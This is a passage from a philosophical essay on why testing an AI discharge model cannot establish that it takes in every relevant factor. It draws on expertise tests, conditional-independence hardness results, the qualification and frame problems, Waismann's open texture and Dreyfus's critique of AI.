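The test shows only that the doctors used something beyond nine features. Some of that information may have been elsewhere in the patient's record, where a system that read more could find it. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, but admitting a patient makes an urgent procedure easier to carry out. Alur and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, but point out that in these hospitals a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that returning patients reveal many of the mistaken discharges. The test doesn't show what the doctors noticed.

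*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) argues that extra information may also make no difference to what anyone should do. Suppose two patients look the same in the record, but a doctor can tell that one has a 30% risk and the other a 50% risk. If the hospital admits everyone above 5%, it should admit both. The doctor's knowledge is real but should not change the decision, so a system that lacks it has not missed a relevant factor. A significant result on the expertise test is therefore only a first step towards showing that a system overlooks something relevant.

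### When the expert's action changes the outcome

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to college advising. It describes a student, based on a real case, whose medical condition made it hard to walk long distances. The adviser built a timetable of classes in nearby rooms, which an algorithm using the university's data would never have done.

Schechtman and colleagues used data from a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers received an algorithm's warnings about struggling students. Students in the programme graduated at a higher rate than those with ordinary advising. The advisers logged what they did at each meeting, choosing from 20 types of action such as correcting a timetable or recommending career counselling. Schechtman and colleagues paired students with similar data and swapped the advisers' actions within each pair, whereas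 Alur and colleagues had swapped predictions. Five types of action were linked to later grades or re-enrolment in a way that the students' data could not explain. These five made up 67% of the advisers' actions, a share that Schechtman and colleagues call "potentially expertly targeted".

The word "potentially" matters because advice, unlike a prediction, is supposed to change the outcome. A link between advice and outcomes could mean that the advisers knew something, that the advice worked, or both. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Three of the five actions were associated with worse outcomes, which could mean that advisers were picking out students in hidden trouble or that the advice was bad. Students who already intend to come back next term may be more likely to ask for help with a timetable, which would produce a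 link even if the advisers had no expertise. The features also described the students as they were when they enrolled, so an adviser who had looked at last term's grades could appear to have special knowledge.

The advisers' written notes better support the favourable reading, because they show the advisers taking personal circumstances, money problems and career goals into account. Finding out what people use beyond the record will probably require evidence like this as well as the statistics.

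### Why the test needs an assumption

The emergency-room data suited the test unusually well. The nine features came in coarse categories, so many patients matched exactly. With finer measurements, few patients match exactly, and the tester has to pair near neighbours. Suppose one patient in each pair is slightly more anaemic than the other, and this affects both the doctor's decision and the outcome. Swapping their decisions will then add errors even if the doctor used only the record, and the test will wrongly indicate that she used other information.

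No better method can avoid this problem entirely. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, study tests of conditional independence for continuous variables, which can take any value in a range. Suppose a test guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which the null hypothesis is true. Shah and Peters prove that its chance of detecting a real dependence is then also at most 5%, whatever the dependence and however large the sample. A tester could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

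The proof starts with a world in which the expert knows more than the record contains. It truncates the binary digits of a recorded measurement and of the expert's prediction, then appends the prediction's digits to the measurement's. This barely changes the measurement, which now contains the whole prediction. In this altered world the prediction cannot add anything to the record, so the null hypothesis is true. But samples from the two worlds look almost exactly alike, so any test will reject the null hypothesis about equally often in both. Those rejections are false in the altered world, where the guarantee limits them to 5%. The guarantee therefore also limits correct rejections in the original world to about 5%, and a finer construction makes the limit exactly 5%.

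*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. Suppose someone adds the thirtieth decimal digit of one random number to two other random numbers. The two sums will seem closely related, and the first number will seem unrelated to them unless somebody thinks to check its thirtieth decimal place.

A tester has to assume some kind of smoothness, roughly that people with nearly the same record receive nearly the same treatment. This rules out cases such as a doctor basing a decision on the thirtieth decimal place of a blood test, which no doctor does. Alur and colleagues state the assumption in terms of probabilities. If two patients' features differ slightly, the probability of any given prediction may differ between them only by a factor close to 1, with the limit depending on how far apart the features are. Similar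 patients can still receive different predictions, and outcomes don't have to vary smoothly with the features. Under this assumption, with a suitable number of pairs, the false-alarm rate falls to the promised level as the sample grows.

The smoothness assumption is easy to accept for blood pressure. It is less safe for written notes, where "lift working" and "lift not working" differ by one word but call for opposite decisions. A tester who treated those two notes as similar would swap decisions between patients who should be treated differently. The tester doesn't need the assumption when the record takes only a limited number of distinct values, because they can then compare patients who share the same value.

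Most tests in practical use have a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters's theorem requires. For any particular distribution, their false-alarm rate will eventually settle at 5% or below, but the guarantee doesn't specify how large a sample that will take. It was an open question whether a test with this weaker guarantee could eventually detect every real dependence, and earlier claims to have found one rested on faulty proofs. Sutherland's *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (September 2026) showed that no such test exists. Any test with the weaker guarantee will detect some real dependences barely more than 5% of the time, even as the sample grows without limit.

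Sutherland's result is milder than the original theorem, because the weaker guarantee allows useful tests. Sutherland constructs one that, with enough cases, has a better than 5% chance of detecting any real dependence and is almost certain to detect any dependence stronger than a threshold the tester chose beforehand. Without further assumptions, though, nobody can say how many cases the test will need.

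He and his colleagues doubt that carefully hidden digits explain why these tests so often fail in practice. They attribute many false alarms to ordinary errors in estimating how the record bears on each of the two variables. If the hospital's statisticians underestimate how strongly age affects both the nurses' decisions and the patients' outcomes, the nurses will seem to have special insight when they have only taken account of age.

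### Trying to show that people use nothing extra

A hospital might hope to use the expertise test in reverse. If knowing the nurses' decisions did not improve predictions of outcomes made from the record, there would seem to be no unrecorded factor for the discharge model to miss, and nobody would need to list the possible factors.

But a test can fail to detect extra information that exists. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs of patients, the p-value was 0.061, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. With 500 pairs it was below 0.001, though the doctors were no more expert. A hospital that had stopped at 100 pairs could have concluded that the doctors added nothing to the score.

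With more data and a reasonable smoothness assumption, the hospital could put a limit on how much extra information the nurses use across all its patients, but it could not bring that limit down to zero. If a broken lift determines one discharge in 10,000, a study of 3,617 patients will probably not contain an example. The study also has to measure an outcome that the factor affects. A man stranded on the fourth floor may never come back to hospital, and a study that counts only deaths and readmissions would then record his discharge as a success.

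The difficulty grows with the amount the system reads. Many patients have the same values on a score with nine coarse features, so they can be compared. Practically no two patients match if the model reads the whole record, including the nurses' free-text notes, and Alur and colleagues say that their procedure does not extend naturally to records with many features. The hospital would have to decide which differences between two patients' notes it could safely ignore, which would require already knowing which facts might matter.

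## Open-ended relevance: the qualification problem and the frame problem

Step 2 of the argument is that nobody can list in advance the factors that may matter to a decision. To compare two patients' notes or write a checklist for the discharge model, the hospital needs such a list, or at least some way of telling which facts it can leave out. The claim that context is infinite is too ambiguous to defend step 2, because testing could still work under some of its meanings.

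### How a list can fall short

There may be too many factors, or combinations of factors, to write down, but size alone need not rule out a guarantee. If each of the forty home circumstances on the hospital's list is either present or absent, they combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, which is too many to test. The combinations matter because a broken lift, for example, is relevant only to someone who lives upstairs. Yet a programmer can prove that a short routine correctly adds every pair of whole numbers, even though there are infinitely many, because a rule describes exactly what the inputs can be.

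The problem is more serious if no rule generates the list of relevant facts. A broken lift, a carers' strike and a wife who went into hospital that morning have little in common except that each stops a recovered man from managing at home. Someone who knew about the lift and the strike could not work out from them that his wife was in hospital. The phrase "whatever stops him from managing at home" covers every such case, but a tester who has only that phrase still has to think of the cases.

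The world also changes after someone has written the list. A hospital that finished its checklist in 2018 had no reason to ask whether anyone in the patient's household was at special risk from Covid-19. Most new factors are more ordinary. For example, the council might switch to a firm that doesn't deliver walking aids on Fridays.

### The qualification problem

AI researchers met this difficulty when they tried to write down the conditions under which ordinary actions succeed. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out to express in logic how one person gets to talk to another by looking up a number and dialling it. They thought of seven ways this could fail. For example, the page might be missing from the phone book, the caller might be blind, or the person at the other end might suddenly have fallen ill. They could write an exception into the rule for each, but they could always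 think of more. They warned that their proposals were tentative, but thought that "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong" was an important problem for AI.

McCarthy's best-known example of what he came to call the *qualification problem* involves a rowboat. In *Circumscription* (1980), he imagines a program that decides what to do by deducing it from written facts. A rule for crossing a river by rowboat should require unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to use, since the program has to confirm them all before setting off, "and yet anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

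McCarthy makes the same point with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Someone hears the puzzle and proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle never mentions. If you rule out bridges, he suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When you give up and tell him the answer, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy calls him "an inventive dunce". The dunce makes no mistake in logic, since the puzzle's wording doesn't exclude any of his suggestions. Other people just assume that there is no bridge, leak or sea monster.

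*Circumscription* is McCarthy's method for getting a program to make that assumption. Suppose a program knows only that A, B and C are blocks. In ordinary logic, it cannot conclude that there are no other blocks. Circumscription adds a rule. If the program's facts about a property P remain true when another property Q replaces P, and everything with Q also has P, then the program may conjecture that everything with P has Q. Here P is "is a block" and Q is "is A, B or C". The facts remain true after the replacement, and A, B and C are all blocks, so the program concludes that they are the only ones. If it later learns that D is a block, Q no longer fits the facts and the program drops the conclusion. Logicians call this reasoning *non-monotonic*. In ordinary, monotonic logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion that the old premises supported.

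In the boat example, P is "prevents the use of the boat". If the program's facts don't imply that any such thing exists, it infers that none does and plans to row across. It doesn't have to check for sea monsters, or even have a concept of them.

This lets a reasoner act without a complete list, but McCarthy says the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a puzzle, convention guarantees that nothing unmentioned will interfere, but he points out that someone who met six such travellers at a real river would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis.

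Suppose a hospital checks forty home circumstances, finds that the model handles them all, and opens it to every ward. The hospital is conjecturing that nothing outside those forty could mislead the model, which is the same sort of conjecture as that nothing else prevents the use of the boat. The conjecture may be reasonable, but the hospital needs it to get from the list claim to the universal claim, and the forty results are not evidence for it.

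Some of McCarthy's readers thought probability would handle the dunce's suggestions, since bridges and sea monsters are improbable. McCarthy replied that people normally settle on the ordinary reading of a situation before they think of any of these possibilities. Somebody at the hospital must think of lifts before they can give the broken lift a probability. But his reply does not rule out estimating from a sample how often something unlisted turns up.

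### Open texture

The words on a checklist can also leave cases undecided. Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most of our concepts about the observable world have what he called *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define this as the possibility of a case in which neither the established use of a word nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagines going next door to check that there is a cat there. He sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody has had to decide such a case.

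He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can make it precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. We can't remove open texture this way because we don't know where the doubt will come from. Margalit's *Open Texture* explains that no set of rules can settle how to apply a term in all possible situations, because we cannot imagine them all.

Shapiro and Roberts also quote an everyday example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" was once clear enough, but then it became possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the pregnancy and a third to bring up the child. Asking which of them is the real mother has little point, since the word was never adapted to such a case. A form written before then, with a single box for the mother's medical history, would not have been careless, because nobody yet needed the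 distinction that makes the box inadequate.

Suppose the discharge checklist includes "patient lives alone", and the hospital admits a woman whose only companion at home is a robot that can help her up after a fall and call an ambulance. It is unclear whether she lives alone. The nurse hardly needs to settle this, because she can decide by asking whether anyone or anything will get the woman off the floor. But the checklist requires the model to respond to living alone, so the tester must settle whether she does before anyone can mark the model's response as right or wrong. Open texture is therefore more of a problem for the list than for the nurse whose judgment it is meant to represent.

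Many philosophers make an exception for terms such as "gold", which they take to refer to real divisions in nature that science will eventually identify. Waismann used gold as an example of open texture, so they disagree with him, but this makes little difference to the hospital because few people would expect science to discover the true boundary of "lives alone". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a more useful criticism, that Waismann does not properly separate what a word leaves undecided from what speakers don't know. Someone can check whether the lift works, but inspecting the woman's flat won't settle whether a robot counts as company, so the hospital has to decide. Shapiro and Roberts note that deciding is usually easy once the case has come up. People can extend the old word to the new case, refuse to, or coin a new word, though they cannot be sure that the revised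 vocabulary will cover the next unexpected case.

Friedrich Waismann argued that we can never completely verify most statements about the world. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), he reasoned that verification is incomplete because our definitions are incomplete, and our definitions are incomplete because we can always add another detail to a description of the facts. Rudolf Carnap had reached a similar conclusion in *Testability and Meaning*, where he argued that even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies an infinite number of predictions, so nobody can ever check them all. But he added that in many cases we stop testing after a few successful tests because they make us certain enough for practical purposes.

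We can stop checking the paper because we know what else might look like paper and which tests would expose it. Engineers can likewise vouch for a bridge because they know enough about steel. The list of possible checks is endless, but we don't need to run them all if we know which ones can stand in for the others. The hospital doesn't know this about the discharge model, so it can't infer much about how the model would handle the lift from correct responses to stairs and missing carers.

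### The frame problem in logic

The qualification problem concerns what could stop an action from working. McCarthy and Hayes named a related problem, the *frame problem*, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged. In their telephone example, they could not prove that the call would succeed until they added the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

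The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two rules to explain the problem. After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour. After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

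The obvious remedy is to add *frame axioms*, which state what each action does not affect. Two are enough in this example: moving an object does not change its colour, and painting an object does not change its location. But most actions do not change most properties, so with M actions and N properties the programmer has to write almost M × N axioms. A household robot with 100 actions and 500 properties to track would need nearly 50,000, almost all of them too obvious for anyone to say aloud.

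The programmer wants a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic cannot express this rule because its set of exceptions is open-ended. For example, somebody might move an object into a pot of paint, and the program would then have to withdraw its conclusion that the object's color stays the same. This problem was one of the main reasons researchers developed non-monotonic logics such as circumscription.

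The default is harder to state than it looks. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the best-known obstacle, the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive, someone loads a gun, time passes, and someone fires the gun at Fred. By default, living people stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded. These defaults cannot both hold throughout, because either Fred dies or the gun became unloaded during the wait. Simply preferring the fewest changes does not favour either outcome, yet people see at once that Fred dies. Some researchers got this result by applying the defaults in chronological order, so that the gun stays loaded until someone fires it. Others relied on there being a reason to expect Fred to die and none to expect the gun to unload itself.

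Raymond Reiter found a solution in 1991 that often works within ordinary logic. The programmer writes one statement for each property, giving everything that can change it, instead of listing what every action leaves unchanged. For example, an object is blue after an action if the action was painting it blue, or if it was already blue and the action was not painting it another colour. The household robot then needs about 500 statements instead of nearly 50,000. With this and several other methods available, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical frame problem as more or less solved.

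Reiter's method assumes that the programmer knows all the possible causes of each kind of change, which Lormand considers implausibly bold. This assumption matters for step 2. If nobody thought of the pot of paint, the program will deduce that the object is still blue. The method lets people write down briefly what they have already established about an action's effects, but it doesn't help them find effects they have overlooked.

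### Dennett's robots and Fodor's question

In the late 1970s and 1980s, philosophers began using the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how a reasoner decides what is relevant without examining everything. Lormand reports that AI researchers, including Hayes, protested that this had no connection with the original problem. They may well have been right about the name, but the wider problem is the one that matters for testing.

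Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduces the frame problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not work out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans as well as the intended ones. It has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. So they build R2D1, which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It is still sitting outside the room when the bomb goes off, because it has to examine each of thousands of irrelevant implications before it can ignore them.

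R2D1 fails because it has to examine every implication to sort them. Dennett thinks an intelligent agent needs to ignore most of what it knows without first considering it. When he makes himself a sandwich at midnight, he relies on knowing that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, but he doesn't stop to think about such facts.

More knowledge would not help. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, such as a 0.999996 chance that the room is free of elephants and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will move with the wagon. The robot still has to pick out the fact about the bomb from all the others before time runs out. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the old philosophical problem of how to predict the unobserved from the observed.

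Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that the difficulty is more than a shortage of time. In his view, when people decide what to believe, anything they know could turn out to be relevant, much as a discovery in one science can count for or against a theory in another, and no boundary is fixed in advance. For example, the football fixtures seem irrelevant to whether a man can go home from hospital, until someone remembers that the police close the road outside his flat on match days and his carer comes by car. Fodor's claim that any fact could matter in some case does not imply that every fact matters in every case. The nurse who thinks of the match may need only two or three facts to decide.

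Fodor compared the frame problem to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking". Deciding when to stop requires knowing what is relevant, which depends on what one is doing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. If it is making tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare. The robot must therefore recognise its situation before it can tell what is relevant. Hubert Dreyfus saw the start of an infinite regress here, because recognising a situation also requires picking out its relevant features.

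Quick access to facts does not solve Fodor's problem either. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody must first have a reason to search for the two words together. Similarly, a hospital computer could retrieve the fixture list instantly if anyone thought to ask for it.

Fodor concluded that this was a fundamental barrier to explaining human thought as computation. Step 2 does not need that conclusion, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Steven Pinker objects that Fodor takes his standard from what the scientific community has achieved over millennia, which is far beyond the common sense of any one person. The definition of relevance used here follows Pinker's more modest standard. A factor counts only if it would change what a competent person decides, so the discharge model cannot be blamed for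 missing a connection that would take a century of research to uncover. The match-day road closure still counts, because an ordinary nurse who knows the area might well think of it.

### The tester's version of the problem

Someone testing a system for uptake must decide in advance which facts to vary, just as a robot's designer must decide how the robot will pick out the relevant facts. Both must choose from an open-ended set without examining all of it, so either may leave out the crucial one. If the designer has no general method for choosing, it is unclear how the tester could have one.

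McCarthy, Dennett and Fodor were writing about reasoners, and none of them draws this conclusion about testing. Dennett comes closest. He says that we assure ourselves of an agent's intelligence by asking what it would have done in different circumstances. For example, we might ask whether someone making a sandwich would have gone ahead if told that the turkey was poisoned, or that the knife was too fragile to spread mayonnaise. Dennett also wants a sandwich-making robot to be surprised if somebody has glued the beer glass to the shelf. These variations effectively test uptake, but Dennett made them up himself and does not ask how a tester would know when there were enough.

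The comparison between designer and tester is imperfect. R2D1 had minutes, while a test team may have months. The team can consult many people, study past accidents and add to its list after each one. It can also have a language model play McCarthy's inventive dunce and generate thousands of possible complications. This is worth doing because some will be real factors that the nurses forgot to mention. But it also creates a milder form of R2D1's problem, since someone has to decide which complications to test, and most will be as far-fetched as sea monsters. However long the list grows, its length is not evidence that it is complete.

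The tester is worse off than the nurse in another way. The nurse has one patient in front of her and needs to notice only what matters to him today. His daughter may mention the lift, or he may look worried when the nurse mentions stairs. The tester has to anticipate, without such hints, what will matter to patients who are not yet ill. A nurse could therefore cope well with every patient she meets and still be unable to write the test.

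### Limited minds and rules of thumb

A nurse has a finite brain and a finite career, so she can respond to only finitely many factors. It doesn't follow that a complete list of them exists, even in principle, or that step 2 is false. The factors she will respond to depend on which patients arrive and what has happened in their lives. Similarly, an English speaker will understand only finitely many sentences in a lifetime, but no one can write them out beforehand because they depend on what other people will say to her. The nurse's brain may fix how she would respond to each possible patient, but nobody can determine those responses by examining it, and interviews reveal only some of them.

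AI programmers had a practical answer to the wide frame problem. The AI researcher Drew McDermott called it the "sleeping dog" strategy. After an action, the program updates the facts that the action is known to change and leaves the rest unchanged. A robot that takes a cup from the cupboard updates its record of where the cup is and what the cupboard contains. It doesn't check whether there was a spoon in the cup. If there was, its record of the spoon is now wrong, but most cups in cupboards have no spoon in them, so the robot can usually do its work.

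Testers do much the same when they re-check what has changed since the last version of a system, or what has caused trouble before, and assume that the rest still works. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it cannot support the universal claim, because testers save effort by not looking for the spoon. Dennett points out that R1 also failed by assuming that nothing would change except what its plan mentioned.

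McDermott also observed that people make mistakes. A beginner at chess knows all the rules needed to foresee the loss of a queen, and loses it anyway. Dennett makes the same point about people who plan how to get a piano upstairs and discover halfway that they have missed something obvious. Herbert Simon's theory of *bounded rationality* includes such limits in its account of good reasoning. A reasoner with little time should look for a good enough answer and stop when it has one. According to Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, people meanwhile attend to roughly whatever seems likely to yield the most useful conclusions for the least mental effort. If reasoning well never required considering everything relevant, then perhaps the answer to Hamlet's problem is simply to stop when further thought is no longer worth the effort.

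Fodor replied that a limit of this kind still has to be drawn somewhere. A rule of thumb that limits a reasoner to certain information is useful if it is the right information, and saying how to pick it was the original problem. The philosopher Sheldon Chow illustrates this with a deliberately silly rule of considering only the top three items on your shopping list, whatever you are trying to decide. The rule guarantees a quick decision, but almost always a bad one. So it is easy to explain why people's shortcuts are fast, but we still need to explain why they so often lead to something useful.

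Chow argued in 2013 that people do not solve the problem Fodor had in mind. He says nobody makes sure they have considered everything relevant, except perhaps in science or philosophy, where the work is slow and often fails. People get by because of how their knowledge is organised, which he compares to a large bookcase. A simple search will quickly find a Sherlock Holmes novel if the books are shelved by author, but if they are in random order, no method does well except by luck. On this account, a nurse thinks of the lift because years of sending people home have connected walking frames, stairs and lifts in her memory. Chow offers only a sketch of how this might work, and he acknowledges that we don't yet understand how people manage it.

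This seems more plausible than Fodor's view, and it fits the evidence that human judges often miss or misuse information. If people don't consider everything relevant, we can't fault an AI system just for failing to do so.

It does not make the tester's list any easier to write. The universal claim compares the model with a competent nurse, so the question is whether the model overlooks something she would have caught. Both ignore nearly everything, and nothing ensures that they ignore the same things. The model might spot a dangerous combination of drugs that she would have missed, but discharge a man to a flat he can't reach. To find such cases by deliberate variation, the tester would have to know what the nurse notices and the model doesn't. If her attention depends on how some thirty years of experience are arranged in her memory, no one, including the nurse, has a description of it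 to work from.

### An unfinished list need not be infinite

Suppose the hospital discharges about 11,000 surgical patients next year, and no more than five circumstances decide each case. There will then be at most 55,000 relevant factors that year, and far fewer if the same ones recur. At the end of the year, a clerk with enough time and access to everyone concerned could write most of them down, but the hospital needs the list at the start of the year, before it deploys the model. Step 2 requires only that nobody can complete the list in advance, which can be true even if the finished list is short enough to be manageable.

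Whether the tester can specify the relevant factors in advance therefore matters more than how many there are. A tester could handle infinitely many factors by reasoning from a rule that described them all, but a few hundred are enough to defeat the tester if some come to light only after the test.

No one has proved that a rule for generating relevant factors is impossible, and it is conceivable that someone will find one. The case against such a rule is that capable people looked for one for decades without finding it, and that the factors themselves are so varied. It is much less controversial that the world keeps producing new circumstances. Broad checklist headings such as "access to the home" will cover most of these, in the sense that a nurse will know where to file them afterwards. But a test has to vary specific circumstances, such as a working lift, a flight of stairs or a closed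 road, and passing on those does not establish what the model will do with the next circumstance under the same heading.

Step 2 is false in some settings. The rules of chess fix everything that can bear on the legality or strength of a move. Programmers also decided beforehand which facts existed in the miniature worlds of coloured blocks where early AI programs did well. A hospital could create such a setting by restricting the discharge model's input to nine tick-box answers. It could then list everything the model might respond to and, if there were few enough possible answers, test every combination. The man's broken lift would still be a reason to keep him in, but the model would receive that information only if one of the nine boxes covered it.

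## Dreyfus's critique and what learned systems change

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, thought the AI research of the time would fail because of the problem of relevance. Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected that a few million facts about everyday objects would give a computer common sense, but Dreyfus thought the hard part was knowing which of those facts mattered in a given situation. His best-known argument is about programs that follow written rules, so it does not carry over easily to systems that learn from examples. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later made an argument about learning systems that also applies to tests.

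### The regress of contexts

Minsky proposed giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a child's birthday party. Each description would list the facts that normally matter in that situation, so the program could ignore everything else it knew. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian*, objects that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a party. It would need another description to do that, listing the features of a room that indicate a party. But a cake, balloons and wrapped boxes could also be a shop display. To tell the two apart, the program would need to recognise shops and homes by their own features, and so on without end.

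The discharge model would have the same problem if programmers tried to write it as rules. One rule might block discharge for any patient who can't climb stairs and has no working lift. The program would then have to recognise patients who can't climb stairs, perhaps by checking their notes for a walking frame. But the notes might mention a frame because the patient returned it last week, or because it belongs to his wife. A rule for separating these cases would rely on other phrases in the notes, whose meaning also depends on context.

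In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus considers a seemingly neutral way to record every property of an object, using a tree of yes-or-no questions. The programmer has to choose the order of the questions, and that order affects what the program can easily retrieve. Nothing in the physical world ranks one property ahead of another, so the programmer chooses an order that suits some purpose. If the programmer leaves the facts unordered to keep the program flexible, the program has to check every fact in every calculation.

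The regress stops if somebody fixes the context in advance. Dreyfus says the AI programs of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the relevance problem this way, by working in artificial "micro-worlds" where the designers had already decided which few features could matter. He makes the same complaint about two later projects he otherwise admired, because neither produced a system that had to discover that something new was relevant. Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, but only to a small, fixed set of features. Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a computer game by rules such as kicking a block of ice when it came close.

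### Involvement and skill

According to Dreyfus, skilled people escape the regress because they never start from neutral facts. He follows the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people first encounter things through what they are doing with them. *What Computers Can't Do* borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor about a man who bets on horses. He reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday, knows that this jockey is easily upset, and for once bets against the form. He wants to pick a winner, so he notices anything that might go wrong with a horse or its rider. A computer would find the death listed beside the news that the jockey's second cousin had become a dogcatcher in another city. It would have to check the likely consequences of both facts before it could ignore either.

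Dreyfus describes a classroom in similar terms. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners and attends to the marks on the blackboard, but if the room gets too warm, she notices the windows. She takes for granted that writing "open windows" on the board won't open them. Experience has changed what she notices, which guides what she does next. Merleau-Ponty called this loop the "intentional arc".

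*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes a similar change in chess players. Beginners follow rules about features anyone can identify, such as who has more pieces. More experienced players recognize features that depend on the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A master looks at the board for a few seconds and the right move comes to mind, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus see no reason to think the master is still unconsciously following the beginner's rules. Similarly, a new nurse on a ward would work through a checklist, while an experienced nurse would see that a patient won't manage at home.

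The brothers also say that when people read a description of a conversation, or of a job such as hammering in a nail, their answers about what they would do are unreliable and vary with the wording. If the same is true of nurses, a panel reading case notes might decide differently than its members would on the ward, and the hospital would then be grading its model against the wrong decisions.

Dreyfus's account works better for familiar factors than for new ones. He points out that a horse might be allergic to goldenrod, and that people who bet on horses can see why such a fact matters when they come across it. Since anything might bear on anything else, he admits this ability "seems magical". His explanation draws on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on how rabbits learn smells. When a rabbit learns to respond to a new smell, its brain activity for all the smells it already knows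 shifts too, so it has no separate store of facts to search. Dreyfus concludes that the general problem is no longer a mystery. But a rabbit learns to recognise carrots through practice with carrots, and Dreyfus doesn't explain how experience would make goldenrod stand out to someone who has never heard of an allergic racehorse.

### The generalisation argument

By the late 1980s many AI researchers had turned to neural networks, which learn from examples. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the Dreyfus brothers accept that networks might escape the old difficulty, because they can learn to act in a situation without anyone writing a theory of it. But a useful network has to generalise, which means that after learning to give a certain output for some examples, it should give the same output for others of the same type. The brothers ask, "What counts as the same type?"

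They compare the problem to the puzzles in intelligence tests that ask how a sequence continues. Take 1, 2, 4, 8. Most people would say 16, because each number is double the last. But the nth number could also follow the formula

2^(n−1) + c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)

The second part is zero for the first four numbers whatever c is, so any value of c fits the sequence so far. The fifth number is 16 + 24c, which is 16 if c is 0 and 40 if c is 1. With a suitable c, it can be any number. The first four numbers alone don't require the fifth to be 16. People agree on 16 because they share a sense of what is simple.

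A network that answered 40 would have made no mistake about its examples. The brothers say it might have been using a different definition of the type all along, which the new case revealed. A designer can prevent this by restricting the network to certain kinds of generalisation, so that enough examples will single out the intended one. The brothers think this is fine for toy problems, but that much of human intelligence in real life lies in generalising in ways that suit the context. A network restricted like this could not adapt to a context its designer hadn't planned for.

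In their 1992 paper, the Dreyfus brothers note that a network has so many adjustable numbers that even tens of thousands of correct answers don't determine them all. Two networks with different starting values can therefore agree on every training case and, the brothers say, differ completely on new ones, which leaves little reason to trust either. They conclude that a network will share our sense of what is similar only if it also has a human brain's size, architecture and initial connections, and a human's socialisation. In 1988 they had also required human needs and emotions, and a body that can be injured.

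This was too pessimistic. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the philosophical debates, describes language models that researchers trained only on text in which each verb stood next to its subject. Such text fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. The two rules require different verbs after "the keys to the cabinet", where the subject is "keys" but the nearest noun is "cabinet". When many words separated subject and verb, the models made the verb agree with its subject, though nothing in their training had ruled out the other rule. So a network can generalise as people do without a human brain or body, at least about grammar. The researchers could establish this only because they knew both rules and could choose sentences for which the rules required different verbs.

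### The tank story

The brothers illustrate their argument with a story about the US Army, which wanted a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks and trained the network on some of the pictures. It correctly sorted the pictures they had held back. To make sure, they took more photographs in the same wood, and the network failed completely. Eventually somebody noticed that all the original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and all those without tanks from a cloudy one, which meant the network had learned to detect shadows.

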